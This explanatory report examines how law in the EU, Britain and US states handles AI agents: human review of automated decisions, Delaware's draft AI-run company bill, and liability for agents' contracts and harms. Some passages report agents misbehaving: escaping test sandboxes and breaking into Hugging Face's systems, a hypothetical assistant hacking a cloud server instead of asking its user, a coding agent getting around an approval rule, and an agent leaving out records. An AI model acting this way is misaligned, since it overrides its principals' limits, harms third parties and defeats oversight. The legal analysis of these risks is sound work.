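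In San Francisco in December 2026, no general rule stops the chain from leaving the decision to an agent. California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. They may not dismiss someone for taking protected leave, so the employee may have a claim on that ground, but she would have the same claim if a human manager had dismissed her. In August 2026, people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker, although no California law yet specifically required them to.

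She would be better protected in San Francisco from 1 January 2027, when California's privacy regulations would require a chain of this size to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. From 1 July, the chain could not rely solely on the agent. A reviewer who opened her file would find her leave, and the chain could not then use the agent's conclusion, but one who looked only at the attendance data might still confirm it.

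If a manager in each city had clicked "approve" without reading anything, the result would probably be much the same in Paris and London, where token human involvement does not count. In San Francisco after July, once the worker showed that the chain had used an automated system, the law would require the chain to prove either that it had not relied primarily on the agent or that someone had properly corroborated the decision. This helps the worker because the chain holds the records.

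### Closing a gig worker's account

Couriers and drivers who find work through an app can lose their jobs if they lose their accounts. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which has the clearest rule discussed here, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract. The rule covers self-employed workers as well as employees.

The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. It must also employ enough people with the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from punishment for doing so. Software may still allocate deliveries and calculate pay, but workers can ask for an explanation and a review.

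EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't sue the platform under the directive itself. Article 22 of the GDPR may still help the courier. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's staff had taken part, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

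American platform workers have less protection. California's law on dismissal covers only employees, but its privacy regulations also cover contractors at firms above the size thresholds. Colorado's law covers work only if it creates, or may create, an employment relationship, which excludes people who are genuinely self-employed.

### Refusing health cover

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may make that decision, and they must first consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

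This rule is stronger than a signature requirement because it specifies what the clinician must consider. A doctor would break it by signing a batch of medical denials without opening the files, as ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors did with its PxDx system. An insurer may still let software approve claims by itself, which is sensible because prompt payment rarely harms patients.

The rule covers only medical judgements, so software can still refuse a treatment that the policy plainly excludes. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to large employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, because federal law governs those plans. Another 2026 law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

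Colorado's new law covers insurance decisions but exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, unless they are acting as employers. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms also count as compliant. So a patient in Colorado can't use the new right to human review against a health insurer's refusal.

In the EU and Britain, health claims usually involve sensitive data, so the stricter versions of the rules apply. The AI Act adds oversight duties for pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but its list of high-risk uses does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

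### What the rules leave open

Most decisions between businesses have no rule of this kind. The heater retailer's agent can choose a supplier, refuse a delivery or end a contract without anyone's approval. If the supplier is a family company that depends on the retailer, losing the contract could harm its owners as much as a dismissal would harm an employee, but Article 22 does not protect the company.

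The law mostly regulates what a business does to other businesses, regardless of whether a person or software makes the decision. Price fixing, for example, is illegal whether a sales director or an AI agent agrees to it. There are a few exceptions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, a large online marketplace that suspends a trader must let the trader complain, and may not settle the complaint by automated means alone.

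Letting agents decide without human review is defensible for ordinary purchases, where a business can judge its own risks, but less so when a decision could ruin a small supplier. Artzt and deVadoss propose mandatory human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for jobs, housing, health care and finance. Lawmakers could require such review before a buyer ends a contract that provides most of a supplier's income, although large buyers would probably object to the delay.

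The other gap concerns decisions that a person signs without reviewing. Most of the newer laws try to exclude token approval, but none of those discussed here sets a minimum review time. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim clearly hasn't considered the patient's history, but a manager who spends 72 seconds on a dismissal may have opened the file, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

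Weak penalties could widen the gap. California's law on dismissal carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Suppose a proper check costs an employer $100 in a manager's time, and the state catches one unchecked dismissal in ten. The employer would pay an average of $50 in penalties for each check it skipped, half of what the check would cost. Lawsuits could change that calculation. The law gives workers no standalone right to sue, but according to an analysis in the National Law Review, some will probably try under another California statute that lets employees enforce the labour code. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees.

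Another weakness of rights to review on request is that they help only people who ask. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. If the same share of refused borrowers asked for a review, a bank whose software turned down 1,000 people would have to review 50 of them, and the other 950 refusals would stand without anyone having read the applications.

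## Can a company legally operate with no person in charge?

Existing company law lets software make nearly all of a company's decisions, but people or other companies must still hold the formal positions at the top. The Delaware draft bill on artificial intelligence companies (AICs) would change this by letting an AI agent be a company's only manager. Delaware's choices matter because many large businesses are registered there, including 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken.

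### What existing law allows

Most large companies are corporations, and Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a human being. Britain requires at least one human director. But the board can delegate the work. An agent could choose the heater retailer's stock, suppliers and prices while a single human director approved the accounts and checked that somebody was monitoring the agent. A director who did nothing would still satisfy the requirement for a human director, but might breach their duties to the company.

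A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. They can run the company themselves or appoint a manager, which in Delaware can be another company. The state's LLC statute doesn't list software among the persons who can be managers, so a software agent probably can't hold the title. But the members can agree to do whatever the agent recommends, which gives it much the same control.

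In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that the members could then leave. His memberless LLC works roughly like this:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a piece of software directs.
3. The founder puts money into the company and resigns.
4. If the agreement keeps the company alive without members, the software now controls a business that can own property and sign contracts.

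Bayern based this argument on the wording of statutes rather than on a court case, and its last step is doubtful. In Delaware, an LLC with no members must close unless someone joins within 90 days or another period set in its agreement. A founder could set a very long period, but a judge might not accept it.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, saw the idea as a threat. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies with no human controllers would have their greatest advantage over human-controlled ones in crime and other antisocial activities. He also doubted that governments could stop them. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can quickly move to another state. States also compete for registration fees, so a state that banned such companies might lose business to one that didn't.

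A company without managers could also lose its owners. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that keeps collecting payments after all record of its owner is gone. If the owner couldn't be traced, Fagan would generally let the first person to take control of the software keep it, with a bounty if nobody wanted it. The new owner would then have to pay its taxes.

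John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* on the same gap in the law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, summarise its argument that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. This is a weaker claim than saying the law permits it. A supplier may be unwilling to rely on an agent's signature if a court might have to decide whether it was valid.

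### Is the agent itself a legal person?

Companies are legal persons, which means they can hold rights and duties, for example by owning property or being sued. AI agents are not legal persons, and Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws to prevent them from becoming so. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers.

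The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah don't obviously stop a company from following an agent's instructions, because the company is the legal person. The Delaware draft relies on the same distinction. The AIC would own the property and be bound by the contracts, while the agent would only be its manager. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" when it refers to the manager, but nothing in it lets the agent own anything. WHYY's public radio report *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* therefore goes too far when it credits the agent with "a type of legal personhood".

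Other states might not treat an AIC as Delaware does. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, asks whether a court in another state would respect the owner's protection from liability if an AIC harmed a resident of that state. States generally respect this protection for corporations and LLCs formed elsewhere, but they do so under rules they developed for companies run by people.

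### What the Delaware draft would create

In July 2025, Delaware's governor signed a resolution directing the state's AI commission to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies test something new under supervision, with some rules relaxed. By December, a subcommittee was working towards a draft (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The resulting text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and names no sponsor.

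An AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, and one manager, which must be an AI agent. The draft defines the agent as acting "without routine human supervision or intervention", so a company in which a person approved every order would probably not qualify.

The company-law part of the draft would allow a human member, but the sandbox accepts only entities formed under Delaware law, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Every member would therefore be a company or similar body at first. An AIC could not own another AIC.

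People would still have several jobs. The applicant must name an individual as its contact with officials. The member can change the agent's abilities and training, and owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. Managers normally owe duties like these, but suing software for breaching them would achieve little. Under § 81-702, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction.

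| | Delaware corporation | Delaware LLC | AIC in the June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages it | A board of human directors | The members, or a manager they appoint | An AI agent |
| Owners | One or more | One or more | Exactly one |
| Minimum capital | None | None | An amount set by the Secretary of State |
| What owners can normally lose | Their investment | Their investment | Their investment, though creditors may be able to demand more |

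The member must put in enough money to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and must add more when necessary to keep it so. The AIC has to pass five tests:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the business it does.
- It can pay its debts when they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities plus the minimum capital, counting liabilities that may or may not arise.
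- Its cash, or investments that it can quickly turn into cash, at least equals the minimum capital.

The agent must document every action in a signed record. Few human managers do this, and the records could help a court work out what happened. But the agent would be writing evidence about itself. At Andon Market, the agent Luna failed to record most of a worker's late arrivals, apparently because of poor memory. A dishonest agent could leave out much more.

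### What would an AIC know and intend?

Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended. To prove fraud, for example, a supplier normally has to show that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If an agent made the false statement and no employee knew about it, the supplier might struggle to prove fraud.

Under Section 81-103 of the draft, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC know every fact the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. The court would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily careful person could have foreseen.

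Suppose an AIC sells 500 heaters to a hotel company, and its agent has saved a recall notice for those heaters. The AIC could hardly claim not to know about the fault. It might also be treated as knowing if the notice was only among the millions of documents used to train the agent's AI model, although no human manager remembers everything they have read. The draft doesn't explain how an AIC could prove that its agent did not know something. Fasken is also uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

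The presumptions apply to the agent, and the one about knowledge also applies to the AIC, but none applies to the member. They would make it easier for the hotel company to win a case against the AIC, which may have little money. To hold the member liable on the ground of fraud, the hotel company would still have to show that the member used the AIC to commit it.

### Who could do business with an AIC?

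The sandbox would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. The act would expire 36 months after it passed unless legislators extended it. A committee with ten voting members would choose the participants. Those members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, or their stand-ins. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, and nobody could appeal its decision. Officials could suspend a test or order an AIC to close.

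Applicants could ask for exemptions from Delaware statutes, regulations and licensing rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse to exempt an applicant from it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that "we'll find out" which rules companies want to avoid "when people apply."

Banking is the only lawful business that the draft excludes. A reporter asked its principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world. The committee could reject such an application, but the draft wouldn't require it to.

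The definition of "counterparty" is a tighter limit. An AIC may test its business only with counterparties, which must be entities, so individuals are again excluded. The AIC could sell heaters to the hotel company but not to a guest. A shop like Andon Market, which sells to passers-by, could not operate as an AIC. An AIC also could not sell a van to the baker who trades under her own name unless she formed a company first. The draft doesn't specify whether hiring people is part of the test, so it is less clear whether an AIC could employ them.

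Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose the participant's name, its protection from liability, the date the test will end and where to complain. This list doesn't include a plain statement that an AI agent makes the decisions, although the company's name must contain "AIC" or the full phrase. These rules protect only those who do business with the AIC, so they wouldn't help a hotel guest hurt by a faulty heater that the company sold.

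Fasken's article describes another safeguard: each AIC's agent must have limits built in before launch and must check every proposed activity against them before acting. The June draft requires neither, though applicants would have to describe how they would monitor and stop the agent.

The description resembles Norm Ai's compliance system. According to The Innovation Attorney, Norm Ai's staff encode a company's limits into the agent, and a second AI checks each action against them. Fasken may be describing that system, or a version of the bill later than June's. The difference is important because checking actions beforehand could prevent an accident that a record would only help people deal with afterward.

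### A $2 million accident

The draft gives no figure for the minimum capital, but suppose the Secretary of State sets it at $250,000. An AIC has $300,000 in cash and no debts, and passes the other tests. Its agent buys heaters without looking at their safety certificates, and one of them badly burns a hotel guest. A court orders the AIC to pay her $2 million.

| | Before the accident | After the judgment |
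|---|---|---|
| Assets | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Liabilities | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Assets must exceed | $250,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Result | Passes by $50,000 | Fails; needs just over $1,950,000 more |

Section 81-303 seems to leave the guest with $300,000 and an unpaid claim for $1.7 million, because the AIC alone is liable for its debts. Since the AIC was adequately capitalised when the agent acted, the guest can't make the member pay merely by arguing that the AIC was the member's tool or agent. She would need to show that the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. Neither exception covers carelessly buying heaters for a business that sells heaters.

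But §§ 81-402 and 81-403 seem to give her another way to collect. The member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce that duty. After the judgment, meeting it would take just over $1.95 million. If the member contributed that amount, the AIC could pay the guest in full and would have just over $250,000 left.

Both readings have support in the text. The member can point to § 81-303, which rules out liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". This shield would protect almost nothing if every large loss led to a demand for more capital, and Zeberkiewicz has compared the shield to the protection that any LLC gives its owners. The guest can argue that the duty to add capital is the member's own debt to the AIC, so enforcing it doesn't make the member liable for the AIC's debt to her. The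 right to enforce that duty would also be worth little to creditors if it disappeared whenever the AIC could not pay them.

A third provision, § 81-704, requires the AIC to reimburse the member for amounts the member incurs in a lawsuit because it is a member. The exceptions cover breaches of loyalty or care and improper payments to the member, but not a failure to add capital. Under a literal reading, the AIC might have to return the $1.95 million to the member, though a court would probably avoid that result.

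Legislators could settle this with one sentence in the law. For example, they could limit the extra contribution to one more payment of the minimum capital. The guest would then collect up to $550,000. If legislators leave the text as it is, a judge will have to decide who bears the loss, and neither the member nor the guest can know the answer in advance.

Even if the guest's reading prevailed, she might not get the money, because the member would itself be a company, perhaps with few assets, and its owners would normally have limited liability too. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised, but the draft defines that term only for AICs.

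If an ordinary LLC had sold the heater, the guest's claim could also have gone unpaid, since Delaware sets no minimum capital for LLCs. An AIC would be safer for her in that respect. But with an LLC, she might have been able to sue a careless employee, or persuade a court to hold the owner liable because it treated the company as a mere tool. An AIC might have no employees to sue, and adequate capital would largely defeat that argument for holding its owner liable. Section 81-302 does leave the member open to claims about its own conduct, such as choosing an agent it knew to be unsafe.

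### Does anyone need an AIC?

Supporters think AI-run businesses will appear whatever Delaware does. Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, argue that a ban is unlikely to work and that autonomous businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both say a legal form would give claimants a defined entity to sue and make the businesses' conduct traceable. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, calls it irresponsible for the leading state for company formation to ignore the subject.

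At a meeting in June, Callahan said that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use its trading platforms. He argued that when the agents' transactions go wrong, there is no clear party to hold accountable. But this example may weaken his argument, because Morgan Stanley has human directors and a great deal of money, and the customers whose agents trade there also have legal identities. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". The critics Fasken describes say that AICs and no regulation are not the only options, because AI can stay inside companies that people run.

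They are probably right about most businesses. The heater retailer can already let an agent buy its stock, and its suppliers know whom to sue. An AIC would help more if an owner wanted the agent to have clear authority to sign contracts, or if officials wanted to see the records. Anonymous offshore businesses are a poor argument for it, because an owner who wants to hide has little reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

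### Who would escape liability?

Patibanda-Sanchez responded to Hoffman's worry that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Zeberkiewicz described the purpose differently, telling Spotlight Delaware that companies would have an incentive to join because they could test an autonomous business with a liability shield. The two statements are compatible if the AIC has enough money to pay for the harm it causes, but in the $2 million example it does not have enough.

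Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed justification, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, which quotes the Financial Times. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that the shield covers only sandbox participants that follow the rules. The draft is more lenient than their reply suggests, because under § 81-303 an AIC's failure to observe management formalities is not by itself a reason to make the member pay. A participant with a missing record might therefore lose its place in the sandbox but keep its protection from liability.

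Fasken reports another objection, that the risk of losing money is only part of what deters wrongdoing. Managers can also lose their jobs, their reputations or their freedom, and many have a conscience. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network adds that an agent could create hundreds of companies, each with limited liability, and that no punishment would discourage it. He wants every company to have at least one accountable human whose identity has been checked, ideally in person.

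The Delaware draft would meet about half of that demand, because it would give officials a named contact but would not make that person liable for the AIC's debts. Making one person liable for everything an agent does could be unfair, especially to a junior employee with no power over it. Choosing someone who can change or stop the agent would be fairer.

### Is Delaware ready to supervise AICs?

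Christopher Bruner, who teaches business law at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the proposal has no overall plan for dealing with the fallout from AI-run companies. He hopes officials will keep hazardous businesses out, but can't tell from the text whether they will. State Senator Stephanie Hansen was also worried by reports of AI agents escaping from test environments, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

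Callahan replied that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computer systems, while Delaware proposes a legal one. He likened the difference to that between a firewall and a fire code. "When a fire gets through a wall, nobody suggests scrapping the fire code," he said. The two do differ, but a fire code sets standards that a building must meet before anyone moves in, and the June draft leaves most such standards to the committee. Governor Matt Meyer has spoken of "some loose regulation" while people learn where the technology is going.

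The committee could still write strict rules, such as refusing any business that might injure people, requiring insurance, or demanding that a system outside the agent's control keep the records. The draft would not require any of these, so the safeguards would depend largely on who sits on the committee. The public would find it hard to check the committee's work because participants' records would be confidential. The committee would have to publish a final report, but not until after the last test.

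### Who benefits?

Delaware has a financial interest in the outcome. According to Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees from its more than two million companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to that revenue. The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000, so it would take 20,000 AICs to add 1% to the $2 billion. A small experiment would bring in little, but the prospect of revenue from a permanent and popular type of company could make it harder for officials to judge the experiment neutrally.

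Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with business on the project, also has a financial interest in it because it sells AI compliance systems that AICs might need. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the company or what agreements the two had.

James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer fears that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions, and that hidden interests could use the rules to exclude competitors. He asked for documents by 9 November, including officials' conversations with AI chatbots. Meyer's office told WHYY it was reviewing the letter. Zeberkiewicz's law firm replied that practising lawyers have always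 helped write Delaware's company statutes and that legislators make the decisions.

That is a fair description of how Delaware makes company law, but it doesn't answer the question about Norm Ai. Comer has also hinted at federal legislation that would limit what states can do on AI. The law professor Martin Petrin, quoted in the French article *« Aucun humain aux commandes »*, thinks a federal framework would stop states from trying to outdo one another. LoPucki's argument suggests the same, since a strict rule in one state does little if a company can register in another.

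### Where the bill stands

The draft is not law, so nobody can yet register an AIC. Delaware was still considering the proposal on 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). On 30 November, Fasken said it was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, it needs three-fifths of each chamber, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. If it passed in June 2027, the sandbox would have to open by December 2027.

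## Who pays when an AI agent chooses a harmful act?

The business that uses an AI agent usually pays for the harm the agent does. The agent owns nothing, so it can't pay. Some victims can collect much more easily than others. A supplier or customer who made a deal with the agent can generally enforce it against the business, but a victim who had no deal with the business must usually prove that somebody was careless, and it may turn out that nobody was.

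### When an agent signs a contract

Suppose the heater retailer's agent orders 2,000 heaters for $40,000 when the warehouse is already full, and the retailer wants to cancel. In the United States, it can't escape the contract merely because no employee saw the order. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing the action at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition includes modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent formed it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Nearly every state has adopted a similar law, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

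The condition about attribution is open to some dispute. If a thief took over the agent and ordered the heaters, the retailer could say that the order was not its own. That would be hard to argue if the retailer's own agent placed the order through the account the retailer had set up. A secret spending cap might not protect the retailer. When a human employee exceeds their authority, the employer may still have to honour the deal if its words or conduct led the other side to believe that the employee could make it. A court could reason similarly about an agent, so the retailer should tell its suppliers about the $25,000 limit.

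The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), is a template for such rules and has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

Countries may also adopt an optional rule, Article 8, for actions that nobody wanted. The supplier could not rely on the agent's order if two things were true:

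- The retailer could not reasonably have expected the agent to place it.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it.

An order for 2,000 heaters looks normal, so the supplier can insist on payment. An order for two million should make the supplier suspicious, but to avoid paying, the retailer must also show that the order was beyond anything it expected. A retailer that has read IMDA's warning about invented stock figures can't easily claim this about a wrong order, though it might if the order was for $40 million.

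Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms beforehand. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, suggests a right to cancel an agent's purchases within a week if staff review them weekly. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for such deals in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

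### What the Air Canada case decided

A company can also owe money for what its software tells people, even without a contract. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights. Air Canada then refused a refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

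In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The adjudicator found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another.

The adjudicator found negligent misrepresentation and did not decide that the chatbot had made a binding promise, although people often describe the case that way. The two grounds lead to almost the same sum here, but in other cases the sums can differ a lot. Suppose a dealer's chatbot offers a $20,000 car for $1, and a customer spends $30 travelling to collect it. If the offer were binding, the dealer would owe the customer a car. Damages for misrepresentation would only restore the customer's earlier position,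 so they might be $30, and perhaps nothing if no sensible person would have believed the offer.

The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* repeats another popular version of the case, in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. That was how the adjudicator described the implication of the airline's argument. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and never explained why. It also relied on contract terms without producing them. A better-prepared company might have more success, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Still, it's hard to think of a good reason why a firm should be responsible for its web pages but not for its chatbot.

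### A trade at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's consent. Four of the judges agreed with the trial judge that reversing the trades made Quoine liable to B2C2, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

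Quoine had argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and the seller knew it. No person at B2C2 had watched the trades happen, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed. Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the program's offer, and had tried to take advantage of this, but it could not. The dissenting judge would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen that the trades resulted from a serious error.

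B2C2's program followed fixed rules, so its programmer could at least have thought about the prices it might offer. Someone who instructs an AI agent may never have imagined the deal it makes. Suppose a supplier's faulty software quotes a retailer's agent 8 cents for a $20 heater, and the agent orders 2,000 of them for $160. The supplier would have to deliver if the court considered only what the retailer's staff knew, because they knew nothing about the deal, but it could cancel if the court considered what a reasonable buyer would have thought.

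The dissenting judge's test seems to suit AI agents better, since it doesn't depend on what was in the mind of someone who never thought about the deal. The working group objects that firms would be less certain which contracts were safe, because a judge would decide afterwards what was commercially reasonable. That uncertainty seems tolerable when prices are wrong by a factor of 250, but not for ordinary bargains.

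### An agent that breaks into a server

Contracts usually bind only the parties to them, so they offer little help to people outside them. IMDA's working group examined this problem through a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by Company Y. She keeps her name, telephone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z, and tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or drastic.

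Alice asks the agent to book a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The document with her details is stored with Z, whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get them. This disrupts Z's business and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and thieves use some of them to steal people's identities. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice first, but it judged that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

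The paper gives no amounts, so suppose that Z loses $300,000 and 50 of its customers lose $4,000 each, for a total of $500,000. Such a case is now plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A member of the working group also described a real coding agent that needed approval for a change from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the rule.

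### Why a negligence claim might fail

To win a negligence claim, Z must show that someone owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused its loss. The loss must also be of a reasonably foreseeable kind.

The law does not generally require anyone to foresee exactly how harm will happen, so an agent's unpredictability matters less than it may seem. The working group gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might never have expected theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent could lose people money, and that may be enough.

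The class-booking case is harder. A company that sells an assistant for restaurant bookings should expect some wrong bookings and wasted deposits. Arguably, though, a cyberattack is so far out of proportion to the task that nobody could have foreseen this kind of loss. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave in unexpected ways, so those who build and use them have accepted the risk. Others doubted that this was enough, because foreseeing that something will go wrong is different from foreseeing a particular type of harm. The defence that the loss was unforeseeable was probably stronger before July 2026, because a company that releases a similar agent today has read about Hugging Face.

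Z also has to prove what went wrong. The cause may lie in the model's training, Company Y's design or Alice's instructions, and the companies Z would be suing hold most of the evidence. The agent's written reasoning is useful but may not accurately describe how it reached its decision. If an expert charged $50,000 to investigate, paying could make sense for Z, but someone who had lost $4,000 could not afford to sue alone.

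Each party's position looks roughly like this:

| Party | Could it have prevented the hack? | Its best argument against paying | Could it pay $500,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, by training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts | It had no dealings with Z and didn't know how Alice would use the model | Probably |
| Maker of the browser tool | Perhaps, by blocking known harmful sites | The tool worked as intended | Depends on its size |
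| Company Y | Yes, by testing the agent and building in approval for risky actions | It took reasonable care and warned users about unexpected actions | Depends on its size and insurance |
| Alice | Hardly, short of watching the agent all night | She told it to ask first | Probably not |
| Z | Perhaps, with stronger security | It met industry standards | It bears its own loss if nobody else pays |
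| Z's customers | No | None needed, as they only make claims | They bear their own losses if nobody else pays |

Company Y seems the best target. Alice's instruction was only text, which the agent could reason its way around, while Company Y could have written software that blocked risky actions until she approved them. Its terms make users responsible for whatever the agent does, but Z never agreed to those terms. (The working group thought that such a disclaimer might still affect whether Company Y owed Z a duty, or how far the duty went.)

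If the user were the heater retailer, it would be more exposed to liability than Alice. A business chooses what its agent can access and which jobs the agent does, and courts would probably expect the business to add its own safeguards. But if every company in the chain took reasonable care, a negligence claim would still fail, and Z and its customers would bear the full $500,000.

### Making someone pay without fault

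If an employee of the retailer had hacked Z to meet a deadline, Z could try to hold the retailer vicariously liable, though the retailer might argue that hacking was outside the employee's job. This rule doesn't easily fit an AI agent, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. Dickinson Wright concludes that a company can't claim its agent went off on a "frolic" of its own. But a tool can't be negligent, so Z would have to show that the retailer was careless in using it.

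A legislature could extend vicarious liability to AI agents or impose strict liability on particular companies. An old model for strict liability is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 British case in which water burst from a reservoir into a neighbour's mine. Under the rule from that case, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land pays for the damage if it escapes. Some members of the working group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour was like an escape, but others didn't want to class AI agents as dangerous.

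The group also considered making the developer, the system provider and the deployer share liability. One of them would pay the victims first and then recover part of the money from the others. If Company Y had to pay first, Z and its customers would get their $500,000 without proving whose fault it was. Company Y would then argue with the model developer over how to split the cost, which is fairer than leaving the victims to argue with either company.

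Some members of the group objected that strict liability would treat a company that tested its agent thoroughly just like one that did not. Both would owe the same for a given accident, but testing can lower a company's total costs by preventing accidents. Suppose testing costs Company Y $20,000 and reduces the chance of a $500,000 accident from 10% to 2%. Its expected accident costs fall by $40,000, twice the cost of testing, so it has good reason to test. The worry makes more sense for users, because Alice might be less careful if Company Y always paid. The group included members from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would be among the companies paying, though the paper does not represent their employers' positions.

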